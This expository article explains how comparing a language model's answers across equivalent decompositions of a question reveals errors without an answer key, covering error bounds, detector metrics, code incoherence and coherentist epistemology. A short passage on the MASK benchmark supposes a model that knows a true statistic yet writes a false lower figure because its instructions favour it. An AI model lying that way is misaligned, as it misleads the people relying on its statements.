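# Disagreement Between Equivalent Task Decompositions as a Sign of Unreliable Model Answers

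## Task decomposition and checking a model against itself

A user can check a language model against itself by asking it one question in several equivalent ways and comparing the answers. This suits questions with several steps, because the user can ask the whole question at once or split it into smaller questions and feed each answer into the next. A model that gets every step right gives the same answer either way. If the answers differ, the model has made a mistake somewhere, and the user can tell this without knowing the right answer.

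Bottman and Richardson (2026), in *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs*, tried this by asking Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" in four ways. The model answered "Eleanor Roosevelt" when asked the whole question at once. It answered "Bess Truman" when the question was split in any of three ways: President at the end of the war, then his wife; date the war ended, then the wife of the President at that date; or date, President and wife one at a time. Bess Truman is correct, because Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945, some weeks before Germany surrendered, and Harry Truman succeeded him. The disagreement alone shows that at least one answer was wrong, so the check doesn't require knowing the correct one.

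A *decomposition* is a set of simpler sub-questions whose answers combine to answer the original question. The sub-questions need not form a chain. In another of Bottman and Richardson's examples, to find out how long the Titanic took to sink after hitting the iceberg, one asks for the times of the collision and the sinking, in either order, and then for the difference. A *route* is one way of answering a question, either by asking it whole or by working through a particular decomposition or order. The First Lady question above had four routes.

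The *direct answer* is the model's answer to the whole question asked at once, here "Eleanor Roosevelt". The *decomposed answer* is the one the model reaches by answering the sub-questions in order, with each answer inserted into the next sub-question, here "Bess Truman". Each inserted answer is the model's own, whether or not it is correct, so an early mistake carries into later steps. *Compositional consistency* is agreement between the direct and decomposed answers. Checking it for a two-step question takes three calls to the model, one for the whole question and one for each sub-question (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026, *Operadic consistency*).

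Two routes are *equivalent* if they must end in the same answer whenever every step is answered correctly. The questions must meet this condition before anyone can blame the model for a disagreement, so Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, checked every decomposition in their study by hand. A decomposition can easily fail the condition. For example, "1945" is a correct answer to the sub-question "When did World War 2 end?", but the United States had two presidents that year, so "Who was President in 1945?" has two correct answers. The First Lady routes are equivalent only if the date is specific enough to identify one president.

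### Why check without an answer key

Researchers normally test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with reference answers. Good reference answers are hard to produce, and many existing ones are flawed. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physics faculty and graduate researchers review benchmark questions from their own subfields. On three benchmarks that draw on public exercises and examinations, the physicists examined 152 cases in which every attempt by a leading model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had been marked wrong. They found the model at fault in four. In the rest, the question or its reference answer was defective, or the automatic grader had failed to recognise a correct answer. In one case, a rope tension of P/(3√6) received no credit because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On CritPt, a benchmark of research-level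 problems, the team could check only 56 of 70 challenges because it lacked the people and expertise to review the others.

No one can check some answers directly. Chess engines play far better than people, so even a grandmaster can't confirm an engine's evaluation of a difficult position. But an amateur can see that if the two players swapped positions, whoever now held the better side should get the same evaluation as before. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) builds tests of this kind for chess, forecasts and legal decisions. Greater skill would not solve the problem in the legal case, because a court that jails a suspect never learns whether that person would have offended again if released.

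Forecasts can be checked for consistency before anyone knows whether they are right. For example, a forecaster that gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election has made a mistake, and a bettor could profit from it whoever wins. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) released 3,000 checks on forecasts about events that resolve in 2028.

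Checks like these are *label-free*, meaning they don't require knowing the correct answers. Software engineers had the idea before language models existed. In *metamorphic testing*, a tester runs a program several times and checks that the outputs have the right logical relation to each other. Fluri and colleagues describe their method as a kind of metamorphic testing.

For language models, this line of work begins with paraphrases. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model names the same network for "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on" in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. Their consistency measure ignores whether the network is correct, so a baseline that always guesses the most common answer is perfectly consistent. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency decoding in *Self-Consistency Improves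 Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. To get better answers, it samples several reasoning chains for one prompt and takes the most common final answer. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023) then defined compositional consistency in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, using the example "What is the runtime of the best movie of 2022?" If the model names *Everything Everywhere All at Once* as the best film, its answer to the whole question should be that film's running time. This comparison works even though no answer key could settle which film was best.

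From 2024, researchers used the comparison to decide which answers to trust. Yang, Yan and Agrawal (2024) did so in *Decompose and Compare Consistency* for models that answer questions about images. In 2026, Madhwal and colleagues replaced the model's answer with "I don't know" whenever the direct and decomposed answers conflicted, and Bottman and colleagues turned the degree of agreement into a score for each question.

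### Accuracy, reliability and honesty

Disagreement between equivalent decompositions might be evidence about three properties of a model that people often confuse. *Accuracy* means that the answer is true, *reliability* means that one can trust the model on this kind of question, and *honesty* means that the model gives the answer it takes to be true.

Two systems can have the same accuracy but differ in reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of how consistently a system succeeds or fails on each task. To compute it, one runs each task several times, calculates (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of successful runs, and averages the results. A system that always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails on the other half scores 1, because p is 1 or 0 on every task. A system with an even chance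 of success on every task scores 0, because its p is one half. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but a user can learn which tasks to hand over only with the first system.

This kind of steadiness is one of four parts of reliability as Rabanser and colleagues define it. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, they add robustness (performance holds up when conditions change), predictability (the system's confidence indicates when it is likely to fail) and safety (failures do limited harm). They treat all four as independent of raw capability, so a highly capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one reliable within its limits. Comparing decompositions is a form of robustness test, since it changes a question's form and keeps its content. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also classifies paraphrases and formatting changes under robustness. Users run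 the comparison for predictability, because they want to know whether an answer is wrong before they act on it.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a model believes (B), what it states (S) and what is true (T). It defines accuracy as agreement between B and T, and honesty as agreement between S and B. A lie is a statement that differs from B and is made so that somebody will believe it. When a model is honest, its answers are as accurate as its beliefs. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. A model has an accurate belief but tells a lie if it gives this figure in answer to a neutral question, then writes in a press statement that the rate was below 5% because its instructions favour a low number.

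Llama's "Eleanor Roosevelt" looks like the opposite case. The answer is wrong, but there is little reason to call it a lie, because nothing in the question pressured the model to answer falsely. It is less clear what the model believes, since it gave both names. Ren and colleagues record a model as having no belief about something when its answers to neutral questions conflict. By that rule, a disagreement between routes alone would count as a missing belief rather than dishonesty.

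### Scoring an error detector

This kind of check is an error detector that scores each direct answer and flags those with low scores. The table ranks ten invented answers by how well the other routes agreed with them. The detector flags every answer that scores below 0.5.

| Answer | Agreement score | Direct answer | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | correct | no |
| 2 | 0.90 | correct | no |
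| 3 | 0.85 | wrong | no |
| 4 | 0.80 | correct | no |
| 5 | 0.70 | correct | no |
| 6 | 0.45 | correct | yes |
| 7 | 0.40 | wrong | yes |
| 8 | 0.30 | correct | yes |
| 9 | 0.20 | wrong | yes |
| 10 | 0.10 | wrong | yes |

*Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here three out of five, or 0.60. *Recall* is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, here three out of four, or 0.75. The detector missed answer 3, where the routes largely agreed on something false. A *shared error* is a wrong answer that every route gives, so there is no disagreement to detect. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

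F1 depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. A detector that flags every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the error rate, so its F1 is 0.18 when 10% of the answers are wrong and 0.95 when 90% are wrong, even though it never distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. Madhwal and colleagues found error rates across roughly that whole range when they tested models from strong to weak on a single set of questions.

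*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is less sensitive to this. It is the probability that the score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table has six correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. Two correct answers rank above answer 3, five above answer 7, and all six above answers 9 and 10. So 19 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79.

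Ties count as half a pair, which matters for checks that report only "agree" or "disagree". If the detector in the table only flagged or passed each answer, many pairs would tie and the AUROC would fall to 17/24, or 0.71. A detector that accepts everything, or rejects everything, ties on every pair and gets 0.5. So two published AUROC figures can differ partly because one check gives a graded score and the other a yes-or-no verdict.

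In *selective prediction*, the model answers only when the score is high enough and abstains otherwise. The natural measure is accuracy at a fixed coverage, the share of questions answered. In the table, accuracy is 60% when the model answers all ten questions, 80% when it answers the five with the highest scores, and 100% when it answers only the top two. Bottman and colleagues summarise such results with AUARC, which averages accuracy over all levels of coverage and is 0.78 for the table. A perfect ranking of the same answers would reach 0.89, and a random one would average 0.60, the plain accuracy. A high AUARC may therefore just mean that the model was good at the questions, not that the score ranked its answers well.

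Yang and colleagues use effective reliability, which, unlike these measures, penalizes wrong answers. An accepted answer scores 1 if it is right and -1 if it is wrong, and an abstention scores 0. Abstaining on the flagged answers in the table gives an average score of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for answering everything.

All of these scores use the third column of the table. A user can run the check without an answer key, but a researcher needs one to measure how well the check works, and errors in the key can make the scores wrong. If answer 3 was actually right and the key was wrong, recall rises from 0.75 to 1 and the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.95. When every route supports an answer that the key rejects, the routes may share an error, but the physics audit gives reason to recheck the key as well.

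## What disagreement proves and what agreement leaves open

When equivalent routes disagree, at least one answer must be wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that the shared answer is right, because the routes may share an error. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, illustrates this with two experts who take the same test. They can't both have full marks if they differ on even one question, but if they agree on every question, their shared score could be anything from zero to full marks.

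### A minimum error rate

Over many questions, this reasoning gives a minimum error rate. Let e₁ be the error rate of the direct answers, e₂ the error rate of the decomposed answers, and d the share of questions on which the two disagree. Every disagreement involves at least one wrong answer, so

d ≤ e₁ + e₂

and at least one of the routes has an error rate of d/2 or more. If the routes disagree on 30 questions out of 100, the model has given at least 30 wrong answers, and one route produced at least 15 of them.

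The route with the mistake need not be the direct one. On a two-step question, a mistake in any of the three calls to the model can cause a disagreement. If each call is wrong 5% of the time, the routes could disagree on as many as 15% of questions, although only 5% of the direct answers are wrong.

Comparing more routes can raise the minimum number of wrong answers that disagreement proves. If four equivalent routes give the answers A, A, B and C, at most two of them are right, so at least two are wrong. The four answers to the First Lady question, three for Bess Truman and one for Eleanor Roosevelt, prove only that at least one is wrong. The disagreement alone doesn't rule out that Eleanor Roosevelt was right and the other three answers were wrong.

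The bound falls short of the true total by an exact amount:

e₁ + e₂ − d = (share with two different wrong answers) + 2 × (share with the same wrong answer twice)

A question with one right and one wrong answer adds one error and one disagreement, so both counts rise equally. Two different wrong answers add two errors but only one disagreement, and two identical wrong answers add two errors and no disagreement. Comparing the answers cannot show how many of the matching ones are wrong, so a low disagreement rate d does not set an upper limit on the error rate.

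An upper bound on the error rate requires outside information about one of the routes. Suppose a labelled sample shows that the decomposed answers are wrong at most 5% of the time, and the routes disagree on 10% of questions. Every wrong direct answer either matches a wrong decomposed answer or disagrees with the decomposed answer, so at most 15% of the direct answers are wrong.

The same logic applies to rules other than "these answers must match", such as the rule that two rival parties can't each have a 60% chance of winning the same election. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules without exceptions so that every violation would be a real mistake, even though this meant finding fewer mistakes. Whether a test finds any mistakes also depends on how hard the tester looks. When Fluri and colleagues searched for chess positions likely to trip up the engine Leela, they found up to nine times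 as many failures as with random positions.

### Error bounds for generated code and for graders

This kind of bound suits programs because anyone can run two of them on the same input and compare the outputs. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, had 16 language models write ten programs for each of 590 short Python tasks, and ran the programs on about 1,000 generated inputs per task. They define a model's *incoherence* on a task as the probability that two of its programs give different outputs on a random input. The programs are repeated samples from one prompt, not different decompositions, but the same argument applies. Both programs have the same error rate e, so incoherence is at most 2e.

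It follows that the model sometimes fails on any task that shows incoherence. In this sense the method gives no false alarms, provided the task has a single correct output for each input, but any one program for that task may still be right. On average across the models, the method flagged about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. This share varied widely between models, as shown by these results on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written tasks.

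| Model | Error rate | Incoherence | Minimum error rate (half the incoherence) | Share of tasks with errors flagged | Error rate on tasks with no incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 19.5% | 9.8% | 92% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 70% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7.2% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 75% | 1.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 30% | 6.0% |

Llama's error rate was 21.4% overall but only 2.6% on tasks where its ten programs agreed. For Claude 4 Opus, agreement was almost no evidence of correctness. Its programs rarely differed, so the minimum error rate implied by their disagreement was about a nineteenth of the true one. Greater accuracy doesn't fully explain this, since DeepSeek R1 was nearly as accurate and its errors led to disagreement far more often. Some of the errors that Opus repeated may not be real errors. Valentin and colleagues warn that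 task descriptions can be ambiguous and reference programs wrong. If a model consistently read an ambiguous task differently from the reference, its programs would agree with each other and still be marked wrong.

Variation among the samples matters too. With GPT-4o on the other benchmark, MBPP, sampling two programs per task exposed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten exposed 72% and fifty exposed 81%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0.2 to 1 increased the share from 54% to 81%. But raising the temperature also changes the answers being tested, and the model may make mistakes that it wouldn't make at the lower setting.

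Testing can give an upper bound on incoherence. If 299 independent trials, each with two fresh programs and a fresh input, produce no disagreement, one can be 95% confident that incoherence is below 1%, because if the rate were 1% or more, 299 trials without a disagreement would occur less than 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). No number of such trials gives an upper bound on the error rate.

The same logic can also be used to test graders. Developers often have a language model compare two outputs and decide whether A is better, B is better, or they tie. Corrada-Emmanuel tests such judges using only how many times they gave each verdict. In one example, GPT-4 and the creators of MT-Bench, a benchmark for AI judges, graded the same 25 comparisons. GPT-4 chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times, while the creators chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times.

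Suppose a user wants each grader to be right on more than two-thirds of the comparisons where A is better, more than two-thirds of those where B is better, and more than two-thirds of the true ties. GPT-4 chose A only 4 times, so it can meet this standard only if A is better in at most 5 comparisons. It called 3 ties, so there can be at most 4 true ties. The creators chose B 10 times, so they can meet the standard only if B is better in at most 14 comparisons. These limits add up to 23, but there were 25 comparisons, so at least one grader falls short whatever the correct answers are.

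Corrada-Emmanuel gives a lower threshold for this example and reports that any standard above 46% would set off the alarm. The counts don't support this, because both graders could be right on at least two-thirds of each kind of comparison if A is better in 6, B is better in 15, and 4 are true ties.

The method works because it covers every possible answer key. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) explains that a conclusion that follows from every possible set of totals in the key must be true of the actual test. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) built such an alarm for yes/no judgements in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*. Corrada-Emmanuel compares these alarms to smoke alarms, which go off without identifying the cause. The logical alarms also can't confirm that a correct key exists, which is in doubt for MT-Bench because human experts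 agreed with each other only about 80% of the time.

### What agreement is worth under explicit assumptions

Agreement between two routes is not, by logic alone, evidence that their answer is right, but it can be strong evidence under some assumptions about how errors arise. Suppose two routes each answer the same 9,000 questions, every question has ten possible answers with only one right, and each route is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so a mistake on one route makes a mistake on the other no more likely, and each route's errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong answers.

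Both routes are right on 0.8 × 0.8 × 9,000 = 5,760 questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 9,000 = 360. On one in nine of those 360, or 40, they give the same wrong answer by chance. So the routes agree on 5,800 questions, and 99.3% of these shared answers are right.

The direct and decomposed answers disagree on the other 3,200 cases. The direct answer is right and the decomposed answer wrong in 0.8 × 0.2 × 9,000 = 1,440 of these, so the direct answer is right 45% of the time when the two disagree. The decomposed answer is also right 45% of the time, and both are wrong in the remaining 10%. A user who discards the direct answer whenever the two disagree therefore loses 1,440 right answers to remove 1,760 wrong ones.

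On yes/no questions there is only one wrong answer, so two wrong routes always agree. Both routes are right on 5,760 questions and both are wrong on 360, so when they agree, the answer is right 5,760 / 6,120 = 94.1% of the time. When they disagree, exactly one is right, so the direct answer has a 50% chance of being right if the routes are equally accurate.

Now suppose that some errors have a common cause. The model has learned something false that affects 900 of the 9,000 questions with ten possible answers (10%), and it gives the same wrong answer to them on both routes. Each route is still right 80% of the time overall, so it makes 1,800 errors, and the other 900 fall among the remaining 8,100 questions. There, each route is wrong one time in nine, independently of the other. Both are right on 8/9 × 8/9 × 8,100 = 6,400 questions and both are wrong on 100, including about 11 where they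 give the same wrong answer by chance. The routes now agree on 6,400 + 900 + 11 = 7,311 questions, and the answer is right on 6,400 of them, or 87.5%.

| Assumptions, with each route 80% accurate | Routes agree | Answer right when they agree | Direct answer right when they disagree | Wrong direct answers that meet disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten possible answers, independent errors | 64.4% | 99.3% | 45.0% | 97.8% |
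| Yes/no questions, independent errors | 68.0% | 94.1% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Ten possible answers, common cause on 10% of questions | 81.2% | 87.5% | 47.4% | 49.4% |

The common cause makes agreement more frequent and less trustworthy. It also weakens the lower bound on the error rate. Each route is wrong on 20% of questions. If the errors are independent, the disagreement rate implies an error rate of at least 17.8%, which is close to the actual 20%. With the common cause, the bound falls to 9.4%.

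A user who sees only the answers can't tell that this has happened, because the disagreement rate is almost the same either way. With the common cause, the routes disagree on 18.8% of questions, and two routes that are each 90% accurate and err independently would disagree on 18.9%. When the routes agree, the answer is right 87.5% of the time with the common cause, but would be right 99.9% of the time with independent errors. Only labelled answers or some other outside information could show which case applies.

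Adding a third route doesn't solve the problem. With the common cause present, three routes that agree are right 86% of the time, slightly less often than two that agree. The third route sometimes makes an error where the first two are right, which removes some correct unanimous answers, but it repeats all 900 shared errors. Researchers have to measure how large the common cause is in real models and whether it differs between kinds of question.

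### Independent witnesses and the dispute over coherence

Philosophers reached similar conditions while arguing about whether coherence, the way beliefs fit together and support each other, is evidence that they are true. In 1946, C. I. Lewis compared the question to testimony. Several witnesses may each be unreliable, but if they tell the same story without consulting each other, the story becomes credible. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* explains that if the witnesses were lying, it would be surprising for them all to name the same person.

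Suppose, in the model above, that each witness picks the culprit from ten equally likely suspects and is right only 30% of the time, with errors that are independent and spread evenly across the other nine. If two witnesses agree, they are right 62% of the time. This rises to 86% if three agree and 96% if four do.

But Lewis also held that coherence can only increase credibility that the reports already have. In the same example, witnesses who pick at random are right 10% of the time, and the person they name is still guilty only 10% of the time when two or even four of them agree. If something misleads the witnesses so that each is right only 5% of the time, agreement between two of them lowers the chance that they are right to about 2%. Agreement between routes is therefore evidence of truth only on questions where the model does better than guessing. A model with high average accuracy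 can still do no better than guessing on a particular question.

*Coherentism* is the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together rather than by resting on beliefs that need no support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out two old objections to it. One is that a set of beliefs can be coherent without any contact with the world. The other is that any coherent set may be contradicted by another that is equally coherent. Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as observations or reports. Laurence BonJour disagreed with Lewis about whether these beliefs need some credibility of their own before coherence can justify them.

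In *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, Olsson (2002) asks whether more coherence makes a set of claims more likely to be true. Coherence can't do this without further conditions, because a good novel may be more coherent than reality. Olsson also shows how hard it is to separate coherence from other properties of the claims. Suppose two witnesses to a robbery both say that Steve did it, while two others both say that it was Steve, Martin or David. Each pair agrees completely, but agreement on one name is more striking. A measure of coherence proposed by Tomoji Shogenji divides the probability that both claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. If each suspect starts with a 10% chance of guilt, the pair naming Steve scores 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10 and the other pair scores 0.3 / (0.3 × 0.3) = 3.3. Yet the more coherent claims are less probable, because the robber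 is less likely to be Steve than to be one of the three men.

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield make a similar point with a detective story. A detective has strong evidence against a Mr Dunnit, but a credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time of the crime. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding this belief makes the detective's beliefs more coherent, because the twin explains the sighting, but less likely to all be true, because the added belief could be false. Klein and Warfield conclude that coherence isn't a guide to truth.

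Olsson thinks the relevant question is instead how likely claims are once somebody has reported or believed them, which depends on where the reports come from. The two witnesses who name Steve give good evidence if they are fairly reliable and haven't spoken to each other. The percentages in the table above are also probabilities of this kind, given that the routes reported the same answer. Even when the question is framed this way, Olsson finds only a very weak link between coherence and truth.

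In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann likewise treat coherence as raising confidence, other things being equal, when the information comes from independent and partially reliable sources. Confidence in a set of reports also depends on how reliable the sources are and how well the reports fit background beliefs. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, they prove that no ranking of sets by coherence alone guarantees that a more coherent set deserves more confidence, even if everything else stays the same. Olsson proved a similar result by another method.

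Coherentists can accept that individual witnesses, or individual beliefs, tend to be right, while still holding that no belief is justified without support from other beliefs. The impossibility results may therefore not refute their theory of justification. Even so, for agreement between routes to be a reason to trust a model's answer, each route must be better than guessing, and the routes' errors must be reasonably independent. Two routes through one model share the same training and the same stored facts, so they resemble two witnesses who learned about the crime from the same newspaper.

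### The linearity test

For some mathematical problems, a tester can meet these conditions by choosing the sub-questions at random. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed how to check a program against itself and then correct it in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (1993, first presented in 1990). The usual alternatives are to prove the program correct, which is often harder than writing it, or to compare it with a second program. In *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, Warmbrand (2003) warns that two programs written for the same purpose are likely to contain the same mistake.

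Take a program that is supposed to compute the remainder when a number is divided by 7. Remainders are *linear*: the remainder of a sum equals the sum of the remainders, reduced by 7 if necessary. For example, 25 leaves 4 and 38 leaves 3. These add up to 7, which leaves 0, and 25 + 38 = 63 also leaves 0. So there are two equivalent routes to the remainder of 63. One can run the program on 63, or run it on 25 and 38 and add the results. The linearity test does this for many random pairs x and y, and checks each time whether

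f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y).

A program that computes a linear function always passes. Conversely, Rubinfeld and Rawangwong (2026) state in the lecture notes *Randomness and Computation* that if random pairs fail with a probability δ below 2/9, the program agrees with some linear function on at least 1 − δ of all inputs. A failure rate of 5% guarantees agreement on at least 95% of inputs. Lecture slides by Raskhodnikova give the number of trials needed for functions that take strings of bits and return a single bit. If at least 1% of such a function's values would have to change to make it linear, more than 1% of random pairs fail, so a test of 200 pairs finds a failure at least 86% of the time.

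The limit of 2/9 is exact. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong give Don Coppersmith's example of a function that returns 0 for multiples of 3, 1 for numbers one above a multiple of 3, and −1 for numbers one below. The check fails only if x and y are both one above or both one below, which happens with probability 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9. So the function passes seven checks out of nine, but the closest linear function, which always returns 0, agrees with it on only a third of inputs.

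Even a perfect score doesn't show which linear function the program computes. A program that returns 0 for every input passes every check, since 0 + 0 = 0. So does a program that doubles each number before taking the remainder. The tester rules these out by also running what Warmbrand calls the neighbor test, which checks that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the remainder. The doubling program fails because its output rises by 2. But this test relies on the fact that 1 leaves the remainder 1, which doesn't follow from linearity. Consistency narrows the possibilities to a family of functions, and the tester uses one outside fact to identify the right one. This resembles the view of Lewis and most later coherentists that coherence builds on something already credible.

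Once a program has passed both tests, the same identity can correct its remaining errors. To find the remainder of x, one chooses a random number y, runs the program on y and on x − y, and adds the two results. One repeats this with new random values of y and takes the most common total. If the program is right on at least 7/8 of inputs, each of the two runs fails with probability at most 1/8, so each total is right with probability at least 3/4. After 11 repetitions, there is about a 97% chance that most of the totals are right, and more repetitions bring that chance as close to 100% as one likes. This works even if the program always fails on x, because the procedure doesn't depend on running it on x.

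Correction by random splitting requires a program that is right on most inputs, an exact rule for combining the parts, and parts that are each equally likely to be any input. The third requirement makes correction possible because if y is a random number, x − y is also random, whatever x is. Even a difficult x therefore splits into two random inputs, and the program's average accuracy applies to both. Warmbrand calls this property *random self-reducibility*, and multiplication and several other numerical problems have it.

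Most questions people ask language models don't have this property. The First Lady question leads to sub-questions about the end of the war and the President at that time, and neither is a random draw from the questions the model usually gets right. A question may also have only a few natural decompositions, which may all depend on the same fact. If the model has that fact wrong, every decomposition repeats the mistake, and taking the most common answer makes the mistake look well supported.

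## Building equivalent decompositions and comparing their answers

A disagreement proves an error only if the routes are equivalent and the two answers differ in meaning. Both conditions are harder to meet with ordinary questions than with remainders, because a sub-question can lose part of the original question's meaning and two differently worded answers can mean the same thing.

### Questions as trees

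Bottman and Richardson describe a decomposition as a tree of questions with blanks. The First Lady question splits into three:

- Q1: When did World War 2 end?
- Q2: Who was President at ___?
- Q3: Who was ___'s wife?

The answer to Q1 fills the blank in Q2, and the answer to Q2 fills the blank in Q3. Each connection from a question to a blank is a *link*. This tree is a chain with two links. Trees can also branch, as with the Titanic question, whose last step has a blank for each of the two times.

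*Substitution* means putting one question into a blank in another, before anyone has answered either. Putting Q1 into Q2 gives "Who was President when World War 2 ended?" Putting a question with l blanks into one of the k blanks in another question gives a question with k + l − 1 blanks, because the l new blanks replace one old one. Bottman and Richardson also let the user give each blank and each answer a type, such as time, duration, place or person. Q3's blank and answer both have the type person, so a date can't go into the blank.

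*Associativity* means that the order of the substitutions makes no difference to the final question. One can put Q1 into Q2 and the result into Q3. Or one can start by putting Q2 into Q3, which gives "Who was the wife of the President at ___?", and then fill that blank with Q1. With ∘ for substitution,

Q3 ∘ (Q2 ∘ Q1) = (Q3 ∘ Q2) ∘ Q1.

An *operad* is a collection of many-input operations that combine in this way. Peter May introduced the idea in 1972 to study loops in topology. Bottman and Richardson call the collection of all questions with blanks the *questions operad*.

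None of this involves any answers yet. A model interprets the tree by turning each question into a rule that takes the inserted answers and returns a new one. Write m(q, v) for the model's answer to question q with v in its blank. If the model were fully consistent, then for every date v

m(Q3 ∘ Q2, v) = m(Q3, m(Q2, v)).

Asking for the wife of the President at a given date should give the same answer as asking for the President at that date and then for his wife. An interpretation that always obeys this rule is an *algebra* over the operad. Substitution is associative regardless of the model, but the model's answers need not obey the rule.

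Bottman and Richardson also note that substitution yields natural English only after some rewording, so the equals sign between questions in the associativity law means only that they have the same meaning. The mathematics specifies which routes must agree once the wordings match, but someone still has to judge that match.

### Four routes from two links

For each link in the tree, a tester can merge the two questions into one or leave them split. Each combination of these choices is a *partial collapse* of the tree and gives one route to the answer. A tree of n questions has n − 1 links, so it has 2ⁿ⁻¹ partial collapses. The First Lady chain has four, shown here with Llama 3 8B's answers.

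| Link from date to President | Link from President to wife | What the tester asks | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| merged | merged | Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended? | Eleanor Roosevelt |
| merged | split | Who was President when World War 2 ended? Who was [that President]'s wife? | Bess Truman |
| split | merged | When did World War 2 end? Who was the wife of the President at [that date]? | Bess Truman |
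| split | split | When did World War 2 end? Who was President at [that date]? Who was [that President]'s wife? | Bess Truman |

The three routes that ended in Bess Truman are not independent, because two of them start by asking for the date and two end by asking for the President's wife. If the routes agree on the date and the President, filling the whole table takes only six different calls to the model. In general, a chain of n questions needs n(n + 1)/2 different calls when the routes agree on the intermediate answers. Ten questions would give 512 routes but only 55 different calls, so the number of routes grows much faster than the amount of evidence.

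Branching trees work the same way. One question used by Madhwal and colleagues asks for the difference in career home runs between the baseball player with the highest slugging percentage in 1954 and the first African American in the major leagues. Its tree has two questions to identify the players, two to find their home runs, and a subtraction, which makes four links and 16 routes. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 142 when asked the whole question, but correctly got 660 − 141 = 519 when it worked through all five steps.

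Bottman and Richardson call a model *operadically consistent* on a tree if all routes lead to the same answer. Experiments so far have been more limited. Bottman and colleagues used only two-question chains, which have one link and two routes. Madhwal and colleagues used longer decompositions but compared the direct answer only with the fully split version. On a three-question chain, that comparison would miss cases where the direct and fully split routes lead to the same answer but a partly merged route leads to a different one.

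### Where decompositions come from

People can write the decompositions by hand. For *BREAK It Down* (Wolfson, Geva and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers split 83,978 questions about databases, images and texts into steps. Each step performs one of 13 operations, such as filtering, counting or comparing, and can refer to earlier steps by number. For "How many states border Colorado?", the steps are (1) return Colorado, (2) return the border states of #1, and (3) return the number of #2. In a quality check, 97.4% of the decompositions were correct.

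Some decompositions don't fit a tree. To find the keyword that appears in the most papers, one lists the keywords, counts the papers for each, and picks the one with the highest count. Both the count and the final choice use the list of keywords, but in a tree each answer fills only one blank. Turning this decomposition into a tree would mean asking for the list twice, and a model might give two different lists.

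Wolfson and colleagues also made a coarser version of the data by merging neighbouring steps. It keeps "What is the birthdate of Jane?" as one step, whereas the finer version first returns Jane and then her birthdate. They merged steps because answering each small piece separately gave a reading system more chances to fail. The same risk applies to the consistency check. If each call is wrong 5% of the time and any mistake makes the final answer wrong, a chain of five sub-questions fails about 23% of the time, and many of the resulting disagreements are not evidence against the direct answer. Bottman and colleagues used the coarser version for two of their datasets.

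*When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) notes that Break also lacks correct answers for the intermediate steps, though it has them for the whole questions. When a decomposition leads to a wrong answer, a researcher can't look up which step failed.

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) worked in the opposite direction, joining single-step questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four steps. As *ConRAG* (2026) explains, two questions can be joined if the answer to one is a named entity that appears in the other. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" joins a question about a place of death to one about a currency. Every question comes with its sub-questions and their answers. The decomposition therefore exists before the joined question, but that question still needs natural wording, which may contain information that the parts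 lack.

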